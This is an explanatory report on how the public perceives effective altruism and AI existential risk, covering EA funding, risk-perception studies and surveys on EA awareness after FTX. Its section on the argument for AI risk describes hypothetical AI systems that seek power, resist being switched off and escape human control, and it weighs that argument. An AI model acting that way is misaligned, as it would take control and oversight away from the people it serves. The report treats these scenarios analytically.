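# How the public understands effective altruism and AI existential risk, and why the risk is hard to explain

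## Effective altruism, AI existential risk and how the two became linked

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how time and money can do the most good. AI existential risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or permanently ends humanity's control over its future. Many people who warn about this risk came to the issue through effective altruism or the rationalist community. The rationalist community is a network around the internet forum LessWrong that studies reasoning and was early to discuss danger from AI.

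Outsiders often treat effective altruism and the warning about AI existential risk as one thing, understandably, since the two share people, money and a history. But a person can accept either and reject the other. The public has learned about both largely through events that have little to do with the merits of the ideas. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism, collapsed in 2022. Critics have called people who worry about AI a cult, and in September 2026 US government officials attacked effective altruism by name.

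### What effective altruists do

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, decided in 2009 to give a large part of his income to effective charities. That November he launched Giving What We Can with his wife, Bernadette Young, and the philosopher William MacAskill. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to charities that achieve a lot per dollar. Within a year 64 people had joined, according to Giving What We Can's *Our history*, and the group celebrated its ten-thousandth pledge in *August News* (2025). These figures count pledges rather than donations, and the group can directly see the giving of only about 30% of its pledgers, according to *Announcing our 2026 strategy*.

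Many effective altruists rely on GiveWell to decide where to give. The organisation, founded in 2007, compares charities by what each extra dollar achieves. Malaria is its largest research area. GiveWell has directed more than $1 billion to preventing the disease, chiefly through insecticide-treated bednets and medicine that young children take in the months when malaria spreads. It estimates that this money will save more than 235,000 lives. That figure depends on a series of measurements, some of them unreliable, and GiveWell pays for studies to check them. It estimates, for instance, that families hang only about 63% of the nets it funds through mass distributions. Even so, saving a life this way costs far less than saving one in a rich country. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, puts the average cost of saving a child's life with measures like bednets at about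 $5,500, while the British and American governments will typically spend over $1 million to save a life at home.

Effective altruists choose among problems by asking whether each one is important (large in scale), neglected (so that one more person or dollar makes a difference) and tractable (work on it can succeed). Preventing pandemics is a standard example. Terrorism has killed about 500,000 people in 50 years and COVID-19 has killed more than 21 million, yet the United States spends many times more on counterterrorism than on preventing the next pandemic.

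Malaria does well on this test largely because it is tractable, since donors know that bednets work. AI risk does well because the possible harm is enormous and few people work on preventing it. Only a few thousand researchers work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems keep to human values, while hundreds of thousands or more work on making the systems more powerful. But no trial has shown how to prevent an AI catastrophe, so donors applying the same test can reach different conclusions. Those who want proof will fund only bednets, while those willing to bet on an uncertain chance of a huge benefit may also fund work on AI risk.

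### Longtermism and the rationalist community

Longtermism is the view that protecting future generations is a leading moral priority. Its supporters usually reason that far more people may live after us than are alive now, so even a small improvement in humanity's chances of survival matters a great deal. Effective altruism is a way of looking for the best thing to do, and longtermism is one contested view about what that is.

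Effective altruists are split on how much priority to give the very long-term future. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, by Pedersen and Moss, reports that respondents formed two clusters, one agreeing and one disagreeing that our impact on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good. Asked to divide the movement's resources, they gave on average about 37% to helping people in the near term, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to animals. AI risks tied with global health and poverty as the highest-rated cause, and roughly 70% of respondents called each a top or near-top priority. People who described themselves as highly engaged gave more to longtermist causes (39%) than the less engaged did (30%). If the highly engaged are also the ones journalists meet, the movement will look more focused on AI to outsiders than it is.

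The rationalist community starts from a different aim, which is to form true beliefs and act well on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 had founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started LessWrong in 2009 for people with this aim, which does not commit anyone to giving money away. Rationalists and effective altruists overlap heavily, but some rationalists do not consider themselves effective altruists, and some effective altruists have no interest in LessWrong.

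### The argument that AI could end human control

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a standard version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), as a series of premises with a probability for each. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps the same premises onto the available evidence. In plain words, with the main disputes marked, they run roughly as follows:

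1. Companies will become able to build AI that outperforms the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion. (Disputed: how soon.)
2. They will have strong reasons to build it, and to let it plan and act towards goals on its own.
3. Some of these systems will have goals that their makers did not intend, because nobody yet knows how to set an AI's goals reliably. (Disputed: whether the errors would be serious, and whether testing would catch them.)
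4. Some of those systems will seek power, since money, computers and staying switched on help with almost any goal. (Disputed: whether they would seek it to a dangerous degree.)
5. People will fail to stop them, and humanity will permanently lose control. (Disputed: whether any AI could manage this.)
6. That loss would be an existential catastrophe, even if some people survived it.

Each step assumes the earlier ones hold, so the probability of the conclusion is the product of the probabilities of the steps. Someone who gives every step 90% arrives at a 53% chance of catastrophe, while someone who gives every step 60% arrives at just under 5%. Two people can therefore follow the argument and find each step more likely than not, yet disagree about whether catastrophe is probable.

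A critic can also reject a step in the argument outright. One such step is what philosophers call "instrumental convergence", the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, including power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the leading defences of this claim in detail and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to support the fear of disempowerment. Defenders of the argument have to show that an AI system would pursue power so hard that humanity lost its own, and not just that power would be useful for most goals.

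There is some evidence on whether AI could escape human control, but not enough to settle much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, repeats a judgement from *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) that evidence of the relevant abilities is growing, but current capabilities remain insufficient for a loss of control. Two months later, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) graded the available studies and rated the plausibility of such scenarios as weak. It attributes that rating to immature tests and warns against reading it as a finding that the risk is low. Because the evidence is limited, experts disagree, and members of the public who say so are correct. The 2025 consensus quotes the International AI Safety Report, which found that some experts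 consider loss of control within the next several years implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be so great.

Not all pessimists base their case on AI that seeks power. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks people's opinions on AI risk into chains of reasoning, includes ten chains in which self-improving AI escapes human control and eleven in which several technologies, including AI, advance faster than human wisdom, and accidents or deliberate abuse cause the harm. Rejecting the idea that AI will form its own plans therefore doesn't address the worry that people will cause harm with dangerous tools.

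None of the six steps mentions charity or future generations. Someone who cares only about people alive today has enough reason to worry about AI, because a danger a decade away would threaten most of them. A commenter on Pedersen and Moss's survey report made this point, asking why anyone would classify AI as a longtermist concern. Longtermism adds everyone who might have lived later to the loss, but it doesn't make any step more probable. However, Pedersen and Moss found that effective altruists who agreed with the longtermist statement were considerably more likely to put AI first. So the people who present the argument to the public often hold an unusual moral view, even though anyone could accept the argument without it.

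### People, forums, money and jobs

The movement's links to AI safety, meaning research and policy work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, go back more than a decade. The 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the case for alignment to a wide audience. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, some of them inspired by effective altruism, then founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The two communities are also closely linked online. LessWrong's *Effective altruism* notes that the EA Forum, where effective altruists argue about priorities, runs on the same software as LessWrong.

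Funding links the two more closely. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, it grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who still supply most of its funds. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving reported committing $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and said it was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

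Coefficient Giving also funds bednets. It set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, on top of more than $1 billion in earlier commitments, and helped pay for GiveWell's largest grant ever, which covers 92 million nets according to *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*. GiveWell directed $427 million to global health and development in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. The movement's best-known charity work and its largest AI safety budget are now about the same size, and both are growing fast. AI safety has also gained other donors. The bulletin's rough estimates for 2026 include $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to the field in 2025, though Coefficient Giving would still account for more than half of the listed total.

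Critics most readily point to jobs as the link between effective altruism and AI risk. Nolan and Forlini (2026) write in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that many effective altruists went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed AI could do both great good and great harm. People from the movement helped start alignment teams at all three companies. Scribner (2026) writes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Scribner also cites *Time* magazine's finding of deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, though neither Dario Amodei, its chief executive, nor Daniela Amodei, its president, has identified as an effective altruist. These ties are awkward in public because the people who warn about the technology have also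 funded and staffed the companies that build it, and outsiders may reasonably wonder what to make of that.

The connection may be weakening. Abi Olvera, a former diplomat who has been around effective altruism since 2017, argues in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that AI safety is becoming a separate movement with its own training programmes, and that many people now join it because of AI rather than EA. Olvera also says that most effective altruism looks nothing like the headlines about doom. That fairly describes where the money and effort have gone for most of EA's history, but it is harder to reconcile with a survey in which AI ties for first place.

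### How many effective altruists there are, and who they are

Effective altruism is a small movement. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, counted the people who used the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes in 2025. They put 58,000 at the level of "exploring", which a visitor could reach by viewing three pages of a website, 10,000 at "actively involved" and 4,900 at "committing to impact". Attendance at the main conferences was 2,943. These figures miss people who give or work on effective altruist principles without using the Centre's programmes, but including them would not plausibly make it a mass movement. Most people will never meet a member, and if they know of the movement at all, it will be from the news.

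The 2024 survey, with 2,078 respondents, also gives the best available picture of who effective altruists are. Nolan and Forlini report that 68.8% were men, 75% were white, 70% leaned left and 4.5% leaned right. The average age was 32.4, and about a quarter were vegan. The organisers caution that nobody knows the movement's true make-up and that less engaged people probably answered less often. Still, a warning that concerns everybody has come disproportionately from young, highly educated men on the left, so a hostile listener can attack them instead of the argument.

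### Ignorance, error and disagreement, and how to measure them

A person may not share the worry about AI for at least three reasons, which are easy to confuse. They may never have heard of the idea. They may have misunderstood it, for example by supposing that the argument depends on machines that hate us, when it depends only on machines with the wrong goals. Or they may understand it and reject it, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* does. More publicity could help people who haven't heard of the idea, and a better explanation could help those who have misunderstood it, but informed critics should be given a counterargument.

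Researchers have three main tools for finding out what people think, and each supports a different sort of conclusion. One is the poll, in which researchers question a sample of people at one time. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 4,890 American adults between July and September 2024 for its Pulse project, partly to learn how many had heard of effective altruism. A good poll can show how common an answer is but not what caused it, and answers can shift with the wording of the question. Some respondents also overclaim, saying they have heard of things they have not.

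In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, or none, and then compare their answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference larger than chance would produce is due to the message. This is the strongest of the three designs for questions about persuasion. Its weakness is that respondents read the message because they were asked to and usually answer minutes later, whereas newspaper readers can skip an article or forget what it said.

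In a before-and-after survey, researchers ask the same people the same questions before and after they see a message, often with no comparison group. Suppose 40% of an audience is worried about AI before a film and 55% afterwards. If a frightening news story broke in the same week and raised worry by 10 points among people who never saw the film, the film may account for only 5 of the 15 points. Researchers can't tell unless they also survey people who didn't see the film. Viewers may also guess which answers the researchers want and respond accordingly.

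## How people judge the risks of unfamiliar technology: nuclear power and climate change

Many lay people feared nuclear power more than experts did, and many fear climate change less than scientists think they should. Researchers have tested a common explanation, that the public doesn't know enough, and found that it accounts for only part of the disagreement in each case. Their results are a useful guide to how people may judge AI, although AI differs from both in some important ways.

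### Why some people ranked nuclear power first

The psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) reviews the best-known evidence. In the original study, *Rating the Risks*, Slovic and other researchers asked three groups of lay people and a group of experts to judge the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Each person gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others against it, so an item 20 times as risky would get 200. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. Members of the Active Club, a group of business and professional people, ranked it eighth. Compared with the lay groups, the experts rated nuclear power as much less risky, but surgery, swimming and X-rays as more risky.

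The experts seem to have judged risk by counting deaths. The researchers found estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items, and the experts' ratings followed these closely, while the lay ratings followed them only moderately. Lay people also considered what could happen in a very bad year. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, and over 25% expected 100,000 deaths or more. The Reactor Safety Study, an official US assessment, had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year. This was partly a disagreement about facts, and lay people may well have been wrong. However, the official figure left out later deaths, such as those from cancer, which respondents may have been counting.

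The kind of danger also mattered to lay people. All the groups rated the 30 items on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether they can control it. Nuclear power was rated at or near the bad end of every scale. X-rays also involve radiation, but people found them more familiar and dreaded them less. The students' and League members' ratings of dread and lethality, together with their estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted their risk scores almost perfectly. The experts' risk scores had no relation to any of the nine characteristics.

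Many of the nine tend to occur together, and the researchers found that two dimensions could represent them all. One is dread, which is highest for dangers that could kill many people at once and are frightening to think about. The other is unfamiliarity, which is highest for dangers that are new, hard to observe and slow to do harm. Lay people consider more than the number of deaths, so they and the experts were partly answering different questions. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on rare disasters, concludes for this reason that calling lay people's judgments irrational is "not entirely accurate".

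Dread has held up better than unfamiliarity in later research. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) found both dimensions, but for half of the hazards, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third dimension. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 hazards, including AI. Similar characteristics explained about 82% of the variation in how risky people thought the hazards were, but a single dimension close to dread accounted for most of that. Some measures of unfamiliarity correlated with this dimension at least as strongly as with the second one.

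How people rate AI on these dimensions depends on what kind of AI they have in mind. An AI that escaped human control would presumably score about as badly as nuclear power, because it could kill huge numbers of people who never agreed to the risk, and it would be new and poorly understood. A chatbot that helps with homework is familiar, and its user can close it. People answering a poll about "AI" may be thinking of either one.

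Respondents in *A data-driven modeling of public acceptance for fusion energy* rated fusion as riskier than existing nuclear energy, which the researchers attributed to its novelty. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) lists familiarity and trust among the influences on how people see AI's risks, but notes a lack of systematic research on how those views form. If familiarity reduces fear, people who use a chatbot every day may come to worry less about AI in general without learning anything about the systems that might replace that chatbot.

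People who find one technological hazard threatening tend to find others threatening too, according to *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026), so some worry about AI is probably worry about technology in general. Social position also matters. In *Gender, Race, and Perception of Risks*, a survey of 1,275 white and 217 nonwhite people, white men on average saw environmental health risks as much smaller and more acceptable than everyone else did. The paper suggests power, status and trust as likely reasons. Effective altruists are mostly white and mostly men, so it is rather surprising that so many of them worry about AI.

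### Science literacy and the split over climate change

According to the deficit model, the public rejects expert views mainly because it lacks information. If this were true of climate change, people who know more science would worry about it more, and people with different values would disagree less as they learned more. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) tested both predictions on a representative sample of 1,540 American adults.

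Respondents answered basic science questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and solved 14 mathematical word problems. They also rated the risk from climate change on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who knew more science or were better with numbers worried slightly less. The correlation with worry was −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for skill with numbers, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Both correlations are tiny, but the deficit model predicts positive ones.

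People's values made much more difference. Kahan and colleagues compared "hierarchical individualists", who respect social rank and dislike collective interference in people's choices, with "egalitarian communitarians", who favour equality and looking after one another's needs. Egalitarian communitarians rated the risk of climate change at 7.4 on average, and hierarchical individualists rated it at 3.15. Higher combined scores for science and numeracy went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12), so the gap was wider among people with higher scores. The gap over nuclear power also widened as scores rose.

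Kahan and colleagues suggest that one person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate but can have a large effect on that person's friendships. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who expresses alarm about climate change might lose the goodwill of colleagues, and so might an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. Both are better off socially if they share the beliefs of the people around them, and someone who is good with evidence can find better reasons to hold those beliefs. Kahan and colleagues describe this account as provisional and say it needs experimental testing.

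The study is good evidence that general ignorance of science does not explain the split over climate change, but a clear explanation of climate change might still help. The correlations within each group are small, and a survey taken at one time can't show what happens when a person learns something new. Knowing that electrons are smaller than atoms is also quite different from knowing how carbon dioxide warms the planet.

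Kahan thinks so too. *Yale study concludes public apathy over climate change unrelated to science literacy* (2012) quotes him as saying that more information can help, as long as no group sees accepting the evidence as betraying its own side. He and his colleagues recommend using messengers from different communities and proposing solutions that fit the values of more than one group.

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025, almost a year before the US government attacked effective altruism. Respondents saw both risks and benefits in AI, and the researchers concluded that it was not a polarised issue, although trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differed by party. If AI becomes as polarised as climate change, a good explanation of its risks will probably achieve less than it could now, so people who warn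 about AI have a practical reason to avoid tying the warning to one party.

### Whether extinction is uniquely bad

A person can also agree with experts about how likely a disaster is but disagree about how much it matters. A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates this. In the version that psychologists later used, people compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people agree that these get worse in that order. Someone who counts deaths will see a greater difference between the first two outcomes than between the last two. Parfit thought the difference between the last two was greater, because humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe, while extinction would also end its future.

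In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 1,251 British and 855 American participants this question, randomly assigning each person one of five versions. Of the participants who ranked the outcomes in the usual order, the table shows the share who thought extinction uniquely bad, meaning that they judged the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying to be greater than the difference between no one dying and 80% dying.

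| Version of the question | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| If humanity survives, it enjoys a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

The researchers chose zebras and sterilisation because they expected people to think less about victims' immediate suffering. Both changes raised the share in Britain, though in the American sample the effect of sterilisation was small enough to be due to chance. The reminder was that humanity could recover from a catastrophe and have a long future, but would have no future if everyone died. It roughly doubled the share, which suggests that many people hadn't thought of this.

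The version with the happy future is harder to interpret. Participants read that there would be no more war, crime or depression, which nobody knows to be true, so those who answered differently were judging a different scenario. Even with the reminder, half of the British and most of the American participants did not find extinction uniquely bad. They need not have misunderstood anything, since someone who cares most about the people who would die can reasonably think that losing the first 80% matters more than losing the rest. However, Schubert and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to see extinction as uniquely bad, and suggest that careful thought might move others the same way.

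People who work on existential risk, or at least put it first, already see extinction as uniquely bad. The researchers recruited participants through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, and kept those who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who read the plain version and gave the usual ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. The sample is very small, but the gap between their 86% and the public's 23% is large. An advocate who argues from the lost future therefore relies on a judgment that most of the audience doesn't share without prompting. People can worry about AI without making that judgment, and 78% of Americans in an earlier part of the study already called human extinction bad.

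Yet most people don't put preventing extinction above everything else, even though they don't think extinction is especially unlikely. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that the median American participant gave it a 5% chance this century, close to the 6% median in a survey they cite of 80 experts on extinction risk. The median American said the chance would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction became society's top priority. Among Chinese participants, the two medians were 15% and 40%. These samples were small, and the estimates vary a lot between experiments. In one of the later experiments, the median estimate among untrained Americans was 12%.

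How highly people prioritize extinction risk also depends on how the question is asked. About 63% of Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority when asked about it alone. When another group ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. They gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do, and 85% of them solved at least two of three practice problems. The training didn't change the priority they gave extinction, and their median estimate of its likelihood was 5%, compared with 12% without training. In another experiment, first considering a threat to a city of one million people lowered the probability at which participants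 said extinction should come first from 20% to 9.5%, but again their priorities didn't change. Participants may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, or they may already have reasoned in roughly this way. People's priorities may also be fairly fixed and depend little on such calculations. People can worry about several things at once, and Hoes and Gilardi found, in an experiment described by the University of Zurich, that warnings of AI catastrophe did not displace concern about AI's present harms.

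### Exponential growth

Some judgments about risk are simply wrong, and the clearest example concerns growth. Something that doubles every six months will be 64 times its original size after three years. A person who notices the gain in the first six months and adds the same amount each time will expect it to be only seven times as large. The error is easy to miss early on, because after one year the two methods give four and three times the original size. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias, and *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a review of the evidence, notes that it occurs even among people with advanced training in mathematics.

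Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, measured the tendency to underestimate exponential growth among 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them studying science or engineering, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. They described a country with 974 cases of a disease, growing by 26% a day, and asked how many cases it would have in 30 days. The median guess was 15,000, but the correct answer is about one million. The researchers told other students that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate of growth, and the median guess rose to 256,000. When they instead asked how long it would take to reach one million cases, the median answer was 30 days, which is correct.

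A short explanation can also help. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, gave some American participants three sentences explaining that cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget this. They estimated the virus's growth more accurately and supported social distancing more than participants who had not read the explanation. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, found similar results with German students. Earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly failed, and Lammers and colleagues suspect that theirs worked because the virus was a personal threat and constantly in the news. So the deficit model is sometimes right, at least when people lack one specific fact and care about the subject.

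Some writers now apply this research to AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that people may be underestimating AI because they expect steady change, whereas it estimates that capabilities double every seven months. It adds that nobody yet knows whether the trend holds for real-world tasks. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) dispute the trend itself in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, to data from the AI testing organisation METR, and found that the steepest part had already passed. They offer this to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not as a forecast of their own. AI has kept advancing quickly since they wrote in February, which gives little support to an early plateau, but a steep stretch of an S-curve can look much like exponential growth.

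People can therefore expect slow progress in AI for different reasons. Someone might accept that capabilities double every seven months but miscalculate the result, and three sentences of explanation might help. Someone who doubts that capabilities will keep doubling, or that "capability" can be measured the way we count infections, has a reasonable objection that explaining the arithmetic won't answer. Skilled forecasters and experts have underestimated AI too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests, starting in 2021, in which skilled forecasters predicted AI's scores on difficult tests. AI improved more than they predicted, and experts had predicted even less progress.

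### Where the comparison with nuclear power and climate change fails

The experts in *Rating the Risks* could compare most hazards by how many people they killed each year. Even for nuclear power, where the estimates were uncertain, engineers had working reactors to study. AI has never taken control from humanity, so nobody can check a layperson's estimate of that danger against a record of deaths.

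The deficit model also assumes that experts hold a common view which the public could learn. Climate scientists largely do, but AI experts don't. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks concerned them most over the five years to 2030. Only 26.8% named weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 23.5% named the centralisation of power, which came second. The experts still gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes, according to MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Those outcomes included harms such as financial loss as well as deaths, so this is not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

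The public may not hear about this variety of expert opinion. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) write that a few powerful people dominate the debate about AI, and that extreme promises and threats get most of the attention. They surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether that debate represented them. A lay person who assumes that all experts expect catastrophe, or that none do, is mistaken.

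Experts generally reassured a worried public about nuclear power. With AI, some of the loudest warnings come from people who helped create the technology, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) names Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever among them. Some listeners may find a builder's warning more credible because it appears to go against the builder's interests, while others may find it less credible because it makes the product sound powerful. People could not determine which view is right just by learning more about how AI works.

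## What Americans knew of effective altruism before and after the collapse of FTX

Very few Americans had heard of effective altruism before FTX collapsed in November 2022, and that was still true in early 2025. By then, two big news stories had involved the movement, the fraud at FTX and the sudden firing of OpenAI's chief executive. Both gave people reasons to distrust effective altruists, but surveys suggest that most of the public never connected either story with the movement.

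### Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried was a student when William MacAskill, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, encouraged him to "earn to give", meaning to take a well-paid job and donate much of the income. Bankman-Fried later founded FTX, was soon worth billions of dollars, and said he would give nearly all his money away. The Christian Science Monitor's *In Sam Bankman-Fried trial, a test of effective altruism* (2023) recounts that FTX advertised during the 2022 Super Bowl. In 2022 FTX's charitable fund, which MacAskill advised, committed about $160 million, much of it to longtermist projects such as AI safety.

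That November, FTX's customers asked for their money back and the company could not pay them. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars in customer deposits for personal purchases and risky investments. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Some people suspected that effective altruism had encouraged the crime. Someone who cares only about how much good money does might talk himself into taking it from cryptocurrency traders and giving it to people in greater need. Bankman-Fried's philosophy came up in court, and prosecutors tried to keep the jury from excusing him because of it (Schwartz, 2023, *Sam Bankman-Fried prosecutors want to make sure jurors know effective altruism is no defence for fraud*). But looking for the best use of a donation doesn't commit anyone to stealing, and MacAskill publicly condemned the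 fraud.

### The firing of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. Other commentators assumed that people afraid of AI had tried to slow it down.

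Later evidence points mainly to a different explanation. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the company's March 2024 summary, the directors acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because they were worried about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work. OpenAI did not publish the full report and had an interest in reassuring customers, but the directors' own accounts also centre on honesty. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly withheld or misrepresented information. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the four, testified in 2025 about a 52-page memo he had written accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

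Safety was a factor in Altman's removal, since Toner also complained that he had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. But Toner and McCauley's links to effective altruism cannot fully explain the removal, because the two could not have done it without Sutskever and the fourth director, Adam D'Angelo.

### How researchers find out who has really heard of it

Some people may say they have heard of effective altruism when they haven't, because they don't want to look ignorant or because the words sound familiar. Rethink Priorities developed a series of checks to address this. It works closely with the movement, but the checks are hardly self-serving, since they make the movement look much less well known.

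Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism* describes a survey of 6,130 Americans in April 2022, seven months before FTX failed. Respondents first ticked every term they had heard of in a list that included effective altruism and 19 unrelated terms, which were there to keep them from guessing the survey's topic. Those who ticked effective altruism then rated their own understanding of it and explained in a few words what they thought it meant.

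The researchers judged the explanations by two standards. To meet the stringent one, a respondent had to write something that a person who had never come across the movement would be very unlikely to write, such as that it uses evidence to maximise the good done by one's donations or career. Mentioning the philosopher Peter Singer, whose work helped inspire the movement, also counted in a respondent's favour. The permissive standard also accepted vaguer answers that were probably, but not clearly, based on real knowledge. The researchers estimated that about 19% of Americans would claim to have heard of effective altruism, but only 6.7% would meet the permissive standard and 2.6% the stringent one.

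A correct explanation of effective altruism isn't enough to show that someone had heard of it, because people can work out from the name that it has to do with finding effective ways to help others. Many respondents said they had done this. Even the stringent group included some doubtful cases, since about 10% of its members also claimed to have heard of "gastronomic realism", an extremely obscure term that fewer than 3% of the whole sample ticked. The researchers suspected that some people had looked up effective altruism before explaining it.

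The checks can also miss people who have heard of effective altruism, since someone who read an article about it two years ago and forgot the details would fail both standards. The researchers still thought their estimates were more likely to be too high than too low.

In later surveys, Rethink Priorities included a term it had made up, "Globally neutral advocacy", so anyone who said they had heard of it was overclaiming. More than 12% of Americans did so in October 2023, according to *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, and about 8% did in 2024 and 2025. Only 5% said they had heard of longtermism, fewer than said they had heard of the invented term.

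It would be tempting to subtract the 8% from the 12% who claimed to know effective altruism in 2025 and conclude that 4% really did. But people may overclaim more for one phrase than for another, and "effective altruism" is easier to guess at than "Globally neutral advocacy". The explanations are a better guide, and they bring the 12% down to between 1% and 2%. Here are the estimates from four of the surveys:

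| Survey | Respondents | Claimed to have heard of it | Permissive standard | Stringent standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 6,130 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 1,300, split between two versions | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
| July–September 2024 | 4,890 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |
| February–April 2025 | about 5,600 | 12% | 1–2% | about 1% |

The fall in these figures is weak evidence that awareness of effective altruism declined, because the researchers made their checks stricter over time, for example by rejecting definitions that respondents had copied from the internet. The 2023 sample was also small, so its permissive estimate could be anywhere from 1.7% to 4.4%. The surveys do show fairly clearly that awareness did not jump after FTX collapsed or after Altman was fired. One percent of American adults is still more than two million people, far more than the few thousand whom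 the Centre for Effective Altruism counts as committed.

### Why YouGov's figure was so much higher

YouGov, a polling company, reported in October 2023 that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism. Rethink Priorities ran a survey in the same week and found 3% by its permissive standard, so timing can't explain the difference.

The main explanation is that YouGov didn't check people's answers. Its earlier poll, *Cryptocurrency, Charity, and Wealth*, asked "Are you familiar with effective altruism?" and counted everyone who chose "yes" over "no" or "not sure". Some of them were probably thinking of something else, because Rethink Priorities found that people quite often confuse effective altruism with ideas from evolutionary biology, such as reciprocal altruism, in which animals help those that help them in return. It is also easier to say yes to a direct question than to an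 item in a long list, which may be why the share claiming familiarity was lower in the Rethink Priorities survey, at 16%, even before answers were checked.

In October 2023, Rethink Priorities tried another version of the question. It showed some respondents the term with a definition and asked whether they knew the term, the ideas, both or neither. About 15% claimed to know the term, but only 5% claimed to know the ideas as well, so two thirds of those who recognised the term said they didn't know the ideas behind it.

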